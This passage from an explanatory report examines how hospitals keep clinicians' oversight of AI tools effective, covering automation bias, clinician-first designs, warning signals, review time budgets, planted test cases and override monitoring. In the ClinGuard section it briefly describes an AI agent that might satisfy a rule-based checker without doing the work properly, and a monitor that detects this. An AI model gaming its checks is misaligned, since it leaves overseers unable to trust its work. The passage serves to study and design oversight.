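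Revising can also make a decision worse. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists became more accurate whether the AI advised them during or after their own reasoning, but some gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. This also happened in the Copenhagen ultrasound experiment. Having clinicians judge first therefore doesn't prevent commission errors, but it lets a hospital count how often clinicians abandon a correct judgement after wrong advice.

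### When the software anchors on the clinician

Having the clinician answer first can also bias the software's advice. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48 percent of clinician-first cases and 3 percent of AI-first cases. In the clinician-first cases, the AI's input included the physician's answers, and it sometimes repeated them despite instructions to disregard them.

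Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight language models on 61 published case records. When they added reasoning from a clinician who had missed the diagnosis, the models listed the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while GPT-5's fell by only 1.7 to 4.4 points when it was set to reason for longer. GPT-4o also repeated 78 percent of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters considered potentially fatal, compared with 11 percent for Gemini 3 Pro on its high reasoning setting.

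A doctor who asks for a second opinion and gets her own back may become more confident in a mistake. Lopez and colleagues found that telling the model the clinician was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy. A simpler safeguard is to run the software on the patient's data before it receives the clinician's view, and hide the result until she has recorded that view. A triage tool that calculates risk from vital signs can easily work this way, as long as its inputs don't include the triage level the nurse assigned.

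### What going first costs

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who went before the AI took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant. The physicians in the trial had to write out diagnoses, evidence and next steps, whereas a triage nurse only has to pick a number. If that takes ten seconds, a nurse who sees 60 patients in a shift would spend an extra ten minutes on it.

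This assumes that the clinician was already examining each patient. If she had only been reading the suggestion and confirming it, examining the patient before she sees the suggestion will take her much more time, but the hospital will get the examinations it had assumed she was doing.

It is harder on a ward to have the nurse record her judgement before she sees the software's output, because alerts interrupt her before she can record anything and a coloured score is always on display. She could still record her worry with one click while entering the vital signs, before the software updates the score. Her concern would then be on record even if the new score is green.

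### Making people stop and think

Recording a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function. Doctors used other kinds, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, long before language models. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of which were wrong.

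Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also warned them when the AI was unsure. The others got one of three forcing functions: they made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, clicked a button if they wanted to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it to appear. People with forcing functions followed wrong suggestions less often than those who saw an explanation immediately, but they still followed some.

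Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. These designs also mainly benefited people with a high *need for cognition*, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking. In a hospital, the staff most likely to accept a bad suggestion may therefore benefit least.

Forcing functions can also make people reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that forcing functions reduced reliance on correct predictions as well as incorrect ones. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and a forcing function raises the errors staff catch from 4 to 6. If it also leads them to reject 3 correct suggestions they would otherwise have accepted, they make one more mistake overall.

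The design may still be worth using if the mistakes differ in severity. Moving a patient from level 3 to level 2 unnecessarily makes other people wait longer, while leaving a patient who needs level 2 at level 3 could kill him. A hospital could therefore accept a few needless upgrades to prevent one dangerous undertriage.

### Clinical tests and the dislike of friction

The clinical evidence for forcing functions is discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. Sherbino and colleagues had also found forcing strategies ineffective against diagnostic bias in an earlier controlled trial without AI, cited in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of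 ophthalmologists' views on reducing anchoring.

Where a design adds effort, or *friction*, may matter more than how much it adds. In *SimClinician* (2025), a computer simulation of psychologists working with AI, requiring confirmation clicks for overrides sharply increased acceptance of the AI's output. No real clinicians took part, so this result shows only what follows from the simulation's assumptions. But it fits Limongi's argument that staff learn to agree when only disagreement needs a justification. A triage system could require the same small effort whether the nurse accepts level 3 or changes it, such as naming the sign that mattered most.

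Too much friction has its own risks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted writing, warns that excessive disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give language models, notes findings that forcing functions may even worsen automation bias and contribute to alert fatigue. Nurses will probably learn the fastest way to fill in a required field if they find it pointless.

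A compulsory wait seems a poor choice for clinical work. Waiting thirty seconds for each of 60 triage patients would take half an hour of the shift, and the nurse might spend each wait answering someone else's question. On a ward, delaying an urgent alert could do harm. Asking the clinician to record a judgement uses the time better, because the hospital can later compare that judgement with what happened to the patient.

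For drafted messages, it may help to ask the doctor a single question about urgency first. When the woman with a swollen calf asks about painkillers, the software could ask the doctor how soon the patient needs to be seen, and show the draft only after the doctor answers. This would make explicit the decision about urgency that the physicians in Biro's experiment made without noticing. Doctors could get into the habit of clicking "routine", so a clinic should first test the question on drafts with planted errors.

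### Putting the evidence beside the draft

People will check an AI's answers only if checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A long explanation of why a discharge summary is correct may not help a doctor who still has to open four screens to verify one dose.

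*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that drafts reports for patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The language model organises the patient's medicines, home readings and conversations into short sections that cover what happened, why it matters and what to do next. Each section sits beside a chart of its data, and the draft flags missing data. The model can't send anything to a patient. The physician edits the text, confirms the medicines, sets the follow-up interval from a menu and approves the report.

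This is a *bounded* drafting interface because it limits the model to preparing the material. The follow-up menu is particularly good because it requires the physician to choose the interval herself.

Three physicians tried the interface on 24 cases. They changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content and rated the drafts about as good as their own reports. Nobody found a safety-critical problem. But the physicians reported that the interface did not save them significant effort, because they felt responsible for checking everything, however accurate the drafts were.

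That is reassuring for patients but disappointing for clinics that wanted the software to save time. The pilot contained no planted errors, so we don't know whether thorough checking would have caught a wrong dose. The physicians may have edited lightly because the drafts were good or because they missed problems.

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) gave 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians a more exploratory display. It plotted each patient's risk over time, listed the factors behind it, and let clinicians open the underlying readings. Senior clinicians used it to challenge the AI's reasoning and took slightly longer, while juniors mostly used it to organise their own analysis. Overall, the clinicians reported less mental effort. They also reported more confidence, though their accuracy stayed about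 the same, which is a mild warning sign.

### Warning signals for doubtful advice

If staff can't examine every suggestion closely, software might flag the ones that most need checking. The June 2026 preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this approach by Qazi and colleagues, who also ran the 2025 planted-error trial in Pakistan. They gave 72 physicians with training in language models six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained a serious planted error.

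Half the physicians saw only ChatGPT's advice. When the others opened the advice, they also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests and a traffic light for the case. Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group that saw both additions averaged 7.6 points higher (95 percent confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9), so the true gain could be small or very useful. The trial tested the two additions together, so it can't show which of them helped.

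Under the trial's registered plan, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the advice, and the software averages the ratings to set the colour of the light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it is above that but below 100 percent, and green at 100 percent. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy is 90 percent. If two models give ratings of 100 and the third gives 60, the average is about 87 and the light is red. If the third gives 75, the average is about 92 and the light is orange, even though that model's confidence is much lower than the others'.

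The traffic light makes physicians more attentive, but it also gives them information about whether the advice is correct. A physician who sees red and rejects the advice may have thought hard about the case or just followed the light, and either would raise her score. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the traffic light with a general reminder to be careful, and then checking how physicians respond when the light is green and the advice is wrong.

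In an invented example, an assistant makes 10 errors in 100 cases, and clinicians catch 4 of them without any warning. With a warning light, they catch 70 percent of the errors marked red but only 20 percent of the rest, because seeing no red light reassures them.

| Errors marked red | Caught among those marked red | Caught among the rest | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 6.0 |
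| 4 of 10 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 3 of 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |

The light helps if it marks more than four of the ten errors. Below that, clinicians would do better without it.

The light is likely to miss errors that the models share. If all three models have learned the same outdated advice about a drug, they will all be confident in it. GPT-5.1 rated advice from its own product, ChatGPT-5.1, so it may also repeat the assistant's mistakes when it judges them. The trial probably understates this problem because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately. The models would not necessarily have made those errors themselves, and a model should detect someone else's mistakes more easily than its own.

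### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has used coloured warnings with real patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of its AI Consult tool in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. The clinicians write their notes, test orders, diagnosis and prescriptions as usual, and GPT-4o reviews each part when they move on to the next. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red warning appears on top of the record, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing.

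AI Consult is therefore a clinician-first design as well as a warning system. It looks for the clinician's errors, whereas in the studies of wrong AI advice, clinicians were supposed to catch the software's. It can also help with omissions, so Penda set it to show red when vital signs were missing, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them.

Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Patient safety reports contained no cases where the tool's advice actively caused harm. These are impressive results for ordinary clinics, with real patients and interruptions.

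The benefit to patients is less certain. At follow-up, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers also judged care from the written record. If the tool prompted a clinician to write down a question she had already asked, her record would look better without any change in care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda, and others for OpenAI, which makes the model.

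Penda had to work hard to get the timing and thresholds right. It first tried sending comments when patients left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then clinicians had often explained the plan and felt uncomfortable changing it. Testing produced too many red warnings about incomplete histories, so Penda made that threshold more lenient. Another fault triggered the next review too early when a clinician acknowledged a red warning, which could produce a string of pointless warnings.

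Red warnings were common even after these changes. The share of visits with the tool that had an initial red warning fell from 45 percent at the start of the study to 35 percent by the end. Korom and colleagues think clinicians had learned to avoid the problems in advance. That may well be right, although some may have learned which words in a note prevented a warning. In a hospital where clinicians make fewer errors, warnings would have to interrupt them far less often, or staff would soon click through them.

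Clinicians can acknowledge a red warning without fixing the problem. An earlier version of AI Consult commented only when clinicians asked, and they used it in about 60 percent of visits. When Penda reviewed 100 of those cases, it found many in which clinicians had not acted on correct and useful comments. The later version made sure they saw serious warnings but left the decision to them. Its effect grew after Penda began actively encouraging clinicians to use it, which suggests that the pop-up wasn't enough by itself. A clinic that copies the design should count the visits that end with a serious problem uncorrected and find out whether the clinician had a good reason.

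### Giving more human time to high-risk cases

A hospital can also use an AI risk score to decide how much human checking each case gets. The best-known test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

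Most of the saving comes from giving a second reading only to women with the top score. Reading every scan twice for 100,000 women takes 200,000 readings. If one woman in ten gets the top score, the AI group needs 100,000 first readings and 10,000 second readings, which is 45 percent fewer. MASAI reported a saving of about 44 percent. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, about 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the control group.

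MASAI relies on low-scored mammograms rarely containing a cancer that the second radiologist would have caught. The researchers checked this by counting *interval cancers*, which women or their doctors discover between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, so the lighter checking did not noticeably increase missed cancers. A radiologist still read every low-scored mammogram, so the trial does not support leaving those cases to software alone.

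Mammography suits this approach unusually well. The software and the radiologist see the same image, and cancers that both miss usually come to light later. Neither condition holds reliably at triage. The number of seriously ill patients whom a shorter check would add to those missed is:

extra patients missed = N × p × (d<sub>full</sub> − d<sub>brief</sub>)

Here N is the number of patients with low scores, p is the share of them who are seriously ill, and the two values of d are the shares of those seriously ill patients whom staff would catch with a full check and with a brief one.

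Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and the software gives 800 of them low scores. A full check catches 80 percent of those who are seriously ill and a brief one catches 50 percent. If 1 percent of the low-scored patients are seriously ill, giving them the brief check instead of the full one misses 2.4 more of them. Saving three minutes on each of the 800 frees 40 hours, or 12 extra minutes for each of the other 200 patients. If 30 of those 200 are seriously ill and the extra time raises the share caught from 80 to 90 percent, staff catch 3 more, for a net gain of 0.6 patients.

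But if the record leaves out the decisive signs, and 3 percent of the low-scored patients are seriously ill, the brief check misses 7.2 more patients while the gain stays at 3. The result depends mainly on that share, so a hospital needs to measure it before shortening any checks, for example by fully assessing a random sample of low-scored patients. If none of 300 sampled patients were seriously ill, the true share could still be as high as 1 percent.

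Workflows need a separate rule for missing information. The drafting interface by Zhang and colleagues also labels each case "urgent", "attention" or "stable". If a patient hasn't done an essential check, such as measuring blood sugar, the software labels the case urgent regardless of the other data. A triage system could likewise send a nurse to any waiting patient whose vital signs are more than an hour old. Only 2 of the 24 cases in Zhang's pilot were labelled stable, so the pilot provides almost no evidence about how safe that label is.

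### Matching the designs to the work

The table lists each design with the error it mainly addresses. "Piloted" means clinicians have tried the design on that kind of work in a small study, and "extrapolated" means the evidence comes from a different task. None of the trials above tested a design on decisions about which acuity level to assign at triage or when to call for help from a ward.

| Design | Error it mainly addresses | Tested on | Acuity | Escalation | Drafting |
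|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician records a judgement first | Commission | Written diagnostic cases, without planted errors | Extrapolated: enter a level before seeing the suggestion | Extrapolated: record worry before the score updates | Extrapolated: decide how soon to see the patient before reading the draft |
| Other forcing functions | Commission; also omission if they ask what is missing | Lay tasks, with poor results in psychiatric risk | Extrapolated: name the main sign when accepting or overriding | Extrapolated: name the worst likely cause, with no added wait | Extrapolated: ask what the draft might have left out |
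| Evidence beside the output | Commission | Report drafting and risk displays | Extrapolated: show the time and source of each vital sign | Extrapolated: show the readings behind the score | Piloted: 3 physicians, without planted errors |
| Warning on doubtful AI advice | Commission | Written diagnostic cases with planted errors | Extrapolated: mark uncertain levels | Extrapolated: mark scores based on old readings | Extrapolated: mark doubtful statements |
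| Software reviews the clinician's entries | The clinician's own errors and omissions | Primary care visits in Nairobi | Extrapolated: question a level that looks too low | Extrapolated: ask about a worrying change with no call | Extrapolated: question a reply that overlooks an urgent symptom |
| More human time for high scores | Missed cases among high scores; may add omissions among low ones | Mammography | Extrapolated: brief look at everyone, longer for some | Extrapolated: bedside visit for the highest scores, with set checks for everyone | Piloted: urgency labels on 24 reports |

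## Time, staffing, audits and practice that keep oversight working

Asking a nurse to give her own triage level before the software shows one helps only if she has time to look at the patient. Before switching on an assistant, a hospital can estimate how much time the reviews will take and compare that with the time its staff have.

### A time budget for review

The calculation adds up the review time for each kind of output:

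minutes needed per shift = sum of (items × seconds of real review) ÷ 60

All the numbers in this example are invented. They describe one nurse with eight patients on a twelve-hour night shift.

| AI output | Items per shift | Seconds for a real review | Minutes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration alerts | 8 | 300 | 40 |
| Drafted nursing notes | 16 | 90 | 24 |
| Drafted handover summaries | 8 | 120 | 16 |
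| Suggested care-plan changes | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 56 | | 88 |

The shift has 720 minutes. If medicines, personal care, charting, phone calls and her break take 660, she has 60 minutes left for 88 minutes of review. She can respond properly to every alert, but then has time for only about 40 percent of the other review. If an emergency admission takes another 40 minutes, she has 20 minutes left, or about 21 seconds for each of the 56 outputs, while a real review takes 94 seconds on average. She will probably still sign all 56, because the notes have to be in the record by morning.

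At that point the workflow still has a *human in the loop*, but she no longer checks most outputs well enough to catch an error. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, likewise considers a human in the loop insufficient when clinicians lack time to question outputs or get too many of them.

The time needed to review each draft is the hardest part to estimate, but reading speed gives a minimum for drafts that need a full reading. Adults read about 240 words a minute, so a 300-word note takes about 75 seconds to read, plus the time to compare it with the chart. If staff sign most such notes within ten seconds of opening them, according to the log, they aren't reading them in full. A longer time doesn't prove that someone read the note, because a nurse may have left it open while answering a call bell.

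Alerts can also arrive close together. Eight alerts in twelve hours averages one every 90 minutes, but three could arrive during the hour she spends admitting a patient. A hospital should therefore work out the budget for its busiest regular hour as well as for the whole shift.

If the budget doesn't balance, the hospital can reduce the number of outputs, add staff, or stop requiring review of every low-harm item. It can use the earlier ranking of steps by harm to decide which reviews to drop first. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, warns that having clinicians review every message is impractical and leads to errors through fatigue. It also warns that ad hoc review is likely to miss important failures, so a hospital that samples outputs needs a rule for choosing them.

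### Guarding review from interruption

An hour of review time is less useful when it is split into two-minute pieces. The best evidence on interruptions comes from medication rounds. In a 2010 study, Westbrook and colleagues watched 98 Australian nurses prepare and give 4,271 doses. Each interruption was associated with about 12 percent more procedural failures, such as not checking the patient's identity, and 13 percent more clinical errors, such as giving a wrong dose. Harder shifts may explain part of this association because they bring both more interruptions and more errors.

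Westbrook and colleagues (2017) then tested a remedy in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention*, a cluster-randomised trial on eight wards of a teaching hospital in Adelaide. On four wards, nurses wore a vest while giving medicines and learned ways to divert interruptions. Staff and patients also got education and reminders. Observers watched 227 nurses give 4,781 medicines. Before the change, nurses had 57 interruptions for every 100 medicines, and 88 percent of these were unrelated to the medicine.

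On the wards with the vests, unrelated interruptions fell from 50 to 34 per 100 medicines. After adjustment, the reduction compared with the control wards was 15 per 100. But nurses found the vests time-consuming, cumbersome and hot, and only 48 percent of those surveyed on these wards wanted the bundle to become hospital policy. Only 39 percent of the observed nurses answered the survey, so the level of support among all of them could be quite different.

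The trial's main outcome was interruptions, not errors. If the 2010 association is entirely causal, 15 fewer interruptions per 100 medicines would prevent about 2 percent of clinical errors, which is a small benefit from an intervention that half the nurses would not want to keep.

The evidence applies best to AI review that staff can do in one sitting, such as checking discharge summaries or replies to patients. A clinic could give a doctor 30 minutes for this in a room without a phone. The evidence applies poorly to triage and ward work, where an interruption may bring urgent information. The healthcare assistant interrupted the nurse in charge to report that her patient was more breathless. A triage department could instead have a colleague answer relatives' questions about waiting times and let urgent news through.

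### A second person checking

Hospitals also try to catch errors by having two nurses check high-risk medicines. In an *independent* double check, the second nurse works out the answer without knowing the first nurse's result. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for example by saying, "This is 5 milligrams, isn't it?"

*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) reports on independent and primed double checks in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the observed doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these (1 percent) and a primed check for 92.5 percent. Among these doses, those that were double-checked were not significantly less likely to contain an error. Where checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29 percent lower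 when nurses chose to do one. Nurses may have paid more attention to a check they had chosen, or those who chose to check may have been more careful anyway.

Douglass and colleagues (2018) found more favourable results in a simulation with planted errors, where emergency nurses prepared medicines either alone or with a second nurse checking. All the pairs noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54 percent of the nurses working alone. Only 33 percent of pairs and 9 percent of single nurses noticed a wrong weight-based dose. The experiment was small, and a systematic review of 13 studies by Koyama and colleagues (2020) found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce medication errors in practice.

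A clinician who reads an AI suggestion before assessing the patient is doing a primed check, and so is a second clinician who reads the same draft, so their two signatures don't amount to two independent judgements. The Adelaide and children's hospital studies were about medicines, which usually have a written order to compare with. A triage level has no such reference, so a second opinion could be more valuable there, but it would also be harder to judge.

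Double checks take too long to be a general solution. In the children's hospital, each one took 6.4 minutes on average. At that rate, double-checking 60 triage patients would take more than six hours. A hospital could make time for a second, independent assessment for a few decisions, such as sending home a patient whom the software and the nurse rated very differently.

### Oversight as staffed work

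Hospitals plan nursing shifts largely by counting patients per nurse. Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, argue that such ratios also limit how many patients one mistake can affect. If a tired nurse has four patients, her mistake can affect at most four people. Software that acts without review could make the same mistake with every patient it serves, even if it is more reliable than any nurse.

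They ask nurse managers to keep a register of every system that takes over nursing tasks. An entry for triage software might record that it ranks the waiting room by predicted risk, that the emergency department's director approved this, and that it replaced the charge nurse's hourly review of the queue. From the last item, the hospital could see that nobody checks the waiting patients every hour anymore.

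They also want hospitals to time nursing tasks before the software arrives and again afterwards, because nobody can reconstruct the earlier figures later. Here is an invented example for one nurse:

| Minutes per shift | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | 70 | 30 |
| Checking AI drafts | 0 | 45 |
| Unplanned visits to patients | 25 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 85 |

A report that covers only note-writing would show a saving of 40 minutes, but the full count shows that the nurse saves only 10 and now spends 15 fewer minutes on unscheduled visits. She may have noticed many early signs of deterioration on those visits. Managers could also track *care left undone*, the tasks that nurses knew were needed but couldn't get to. Park and Newbold expect this measure to reveal trouble before deaths or late escalations do.

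Park and Newbold describe all of this as hypothesis. Their main concern is agents that act between reviews, and they exclude most of today's supervised tools. They quote the nursing researcher Linda Aiken, who said in 2018 that every health technology so far had increased the need for nurses. If AI follows that pattern, ratios may keep working well. A time baseline would still be useful for showing the extra work and supporting a request for staff to do it.

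Meeting a recommended staffing ratio doesn't guarantee that staff have time to spare. Park and Newbold cite a survey of 122 acute hospitals in the United Kingdom in which 82 percent of wards had the recommended number of nurses per bed during the day. The hospitals were still 4,128 hours short of the 35,698 hours of direct nursing that patients needed. Reviewing AI output would compete for time with care that patients are already missing.

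Clinicians expect overseeing AI to take time. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 nurses and 11 physicians in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The clinicians hoped that agents would relieve them of scheduling and paperwork, but expected to watch, check and correct the software instead. The researchers call this *second-order workload*, because it comes from supervising the work rather than doing it. One nurse feared that she would never feel finished, since the system would keep running after her own tasks were done.

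These are mostly predictions from volunteers about software that few of them had used. They fit what nurses reported in the Black Book poll, but neither source measured time. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that clinics using AI scribes measure documentation and review time together. This would show whether a scribe saves time or just moves it from writing to checking.

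### What happens after launch

Hospitals seem to prepare more thoroughly for buying AI than for overseeing it. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in the NHS. When the tools went live, procurement and information governance were relatively complete, but staff readiness, local testing, and rules for monitoring or stopping the software were less complete. Staff also lacked a clear way to resolve disagreements with the AI. Two deployments can't represent a whole health service, and the researchers did not test whether different raters would give similar scores.

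A larger US sample suggests a similar weakness. In 2024, 58.1 percent of hospitals monitored AI after putting it into use, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Such monitoring often measures the model's accuracy, so even these hospitals may not know whether their clinicians are catching its errors.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight after launch. The article doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how the reviewers chose the studies or what they counted as a mechanism. Studies can also leave out routine arrangements, so the finding, if correct, would show that researchers don't report continuing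 oversight, but not that oversight stopped, as the title claims.

### Planted cases

The most direct way to find out whether clinicians catch errors is to plant some. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years with *threat image projection*, in which software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the software displays a message saying that the weapon was fake. The airport can record how many of these fake weapons its screeners catch, and the screeners receive feedback that they almost never get in real work.

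Planted threats may also keep people alert, because they make targets less rare. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found in the laboratory that short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. But the test then changes the catch rate it measures, so a hospital that plants errors for six months and finds that staff catch 75 percent can't assume they will catch as many once it stops.

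Planting a false triage level to test staff could keep a sick patient waiting, whereas a fake gun in a security screening test delays a passenger by only a few seconds. A hospital could assign a colleague to catch every planted error before it affected a patient, but the colleague might miss one on the same crowded evening that the test was meant to examine. It would be hard to justify taking that risk with a patient who had not agreed to it.

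Safer tests use invented patients, or past ones whose outcomes are known. The breast screening service that added old mammograms to its normal workload is a good precedent, since no woman was waiting for those results. A clinic could add a fictional patient's message to a doctor's inbox, with a draft reply that misses a blood clot, and reveal the test as soon as she presses send. Triage is harder to test this way because the nurse needs somebody to examine. An actor could play the patient, but would take up time that real patients need. Tests in a simulation room avoid this, though they probably won't reproduce the effect of a full waiting room.

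Staff should know that the programme exists, though not which cases are fake. The hospital also needs to count false alarms, because people who expect a test may start rejecting good suggestions. If managers use the results to discipline individuals, staff will have a reason to hunt for the fakes instead of checking everything. Staff will also learn to recognise planted errors that look artificial, so the assistant's own past mistakes are better test material than invented ones.

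Results are more reliable for a department than for a person, because one missed case is almost no evidence of how well a nurse catches errors. If 40 nurses each get one planted case in a month and 30 catch it, the department's true catch rate is probably between 60 and 86 percent. That estimate of *d*, the share of errors caught, is good enough for ranking the steps by harm.

### Overrides and their outcomes

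Overrides happen every day, more often than planted cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking override rates, false positives and patient outcomes after deployment, and *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* recommends also tracking whether alerts lead to completed follow-up. The comparison of two triage nurses with the same agreement rate showed that an override rate is hard to interpret alone, so the hospital also needs to find out which overrides were right.

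A hospital can check its time budget for oversight by comparing override rates with workload. Suppose nurses change 8 percent of suggested triage levels when the department is quiet and 3 percent when it is full. If patients are similar and the software is no more accurate at busy times, nurses are probably letting errors through because they have less time. If their overrides are also correct less often at busy times, they may be making some of them to manage the queue. The hospital could then call in a second triage nurse whenever the number of patients per nurse passes a set limit.

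A hospital can get a cleaner baseline before launch through *silent deployment*, which *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes as running the software on current patients without showing anyone its output. If the levels nurses assign differ from the hidden suggestions for 15 percent of patients, but nurses change only 3 percent of the suggestions once they can see them, the suggestions are influencing the nurses. Whether that influence is good depends on how often the software, rather than the nurses, was right about the other 12 percent.

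### When too much agreement is a warning

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for supervising AI agents that coordinate care, treats unusual agreement as a reason for people to take the work back. Its example is finding a nursing-home place for a patient who is leaving hospital. An AI agent proposes each action, such as sending a referral, and a separate, rule-based checker approves the action, returns it for revision, blocks it or passes it to a person.

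If the checker starts approving everything, the agent may have learned the hospital's rules, or it may have found a way to satisfy them without doing the work properly. To set a baseline, the hospital first runs the agent in *shadow mode*, where it drafts actions without carrying them out, and measures how much the checker's verdicts vary. An alarm later goes off if the variation differs materially from that baseline, or if the approval rate reaches 100 percent when nobody has recently changed the rules. The system can then reduce what the agent may do alone and send the remaining tasks to staff.

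The measure of variety is *entropy*. With only two verdicts, approve or reject, it can be calculated as:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of proposals the checker approves. H is 0.47 when the checker approves 90 percent of proposals, 0.08 at 99 percent, and 0 at 100 percent.

Wu and colleagues tested the checker by planting five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or a partly done task marked complete. It caught 91 percent of 1,000 faults in artificial patient records and 87 percent of 500 in real hospital patients' records. But it approved none of the proposals in these bench tests, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests can't show whether the alarm for excessive approval works. The researchers plan a trial at Duke Health and don't yet claim that the checker benefits patients.

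The agreement in ClinGuard is between two pieces of software, so applying the idea to clinicians is an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one. Suppose nurses changed 8 percent of suggested triage levels in the first three months, but only 15 of 500 in a later month. At the old rate they would have changed about 40, and chance alone would rarely bring the number below 28. The software may have improved, the patients may have been simpler, or the nurses may have stopped checking the suggestions.

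For one week, the department could hide each suggestion until the nurse has entered her own level, to check whether nurses agree with the software or defer to it. If their levels differ from 8 percent of the suggestions, the low override rate came from deference. A low rate should prompt an investigation, but it would be a mistake to treat it as proof of carelessness. Setting a target for overrides would be worse, because staff could meet it by changing levels at random.

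### Errors that clinicians and software share

A hospital that compares nurses with software learns nothing from the cases where both make the same mistake. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls the frequency of cases where both are wrong the *double-fault rate*, and warns that a model can become more accurate on average while becoming less useful as a check on people. An invented example shows how:

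| Per 1,000 patients | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone is wrong | 100 | 100 |
| Software is wrong | 100 | 60 |
| Both make the same mistake | 10 | 30 |
| They disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Still wrong if staff settle 80 percent of disagreements correctly | 46 | 50 |

The new software makes 40 fewer errors, but more of its errors are ones the nurse makes too. With the old software, 90 of her errors caused a disagreement that somebody could look into, compared with only 70 with the new one. The final number of errors goes up slightly, but staff have 80 fewer disagreements to settle, which may well justify the extra errors on a busy night.

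The rate depends on judgements that clinicians record before they see the suggestion, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends recording these in every case. It also recommends that reviewers concentrate on cases flagged by known warning signs instead of checking a fixed share of all cases. That makes good use of their time, but a shared error may not trigger a flag, so experts should still see a few of the cases in which everybody agreed.

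### Whether clinicians lose skill

All these checks depend on clinicians who can still recognise a wrong answer. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that operators' skills deteriorate without use, yet operators have to take over when something unusual happens.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced such a system. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

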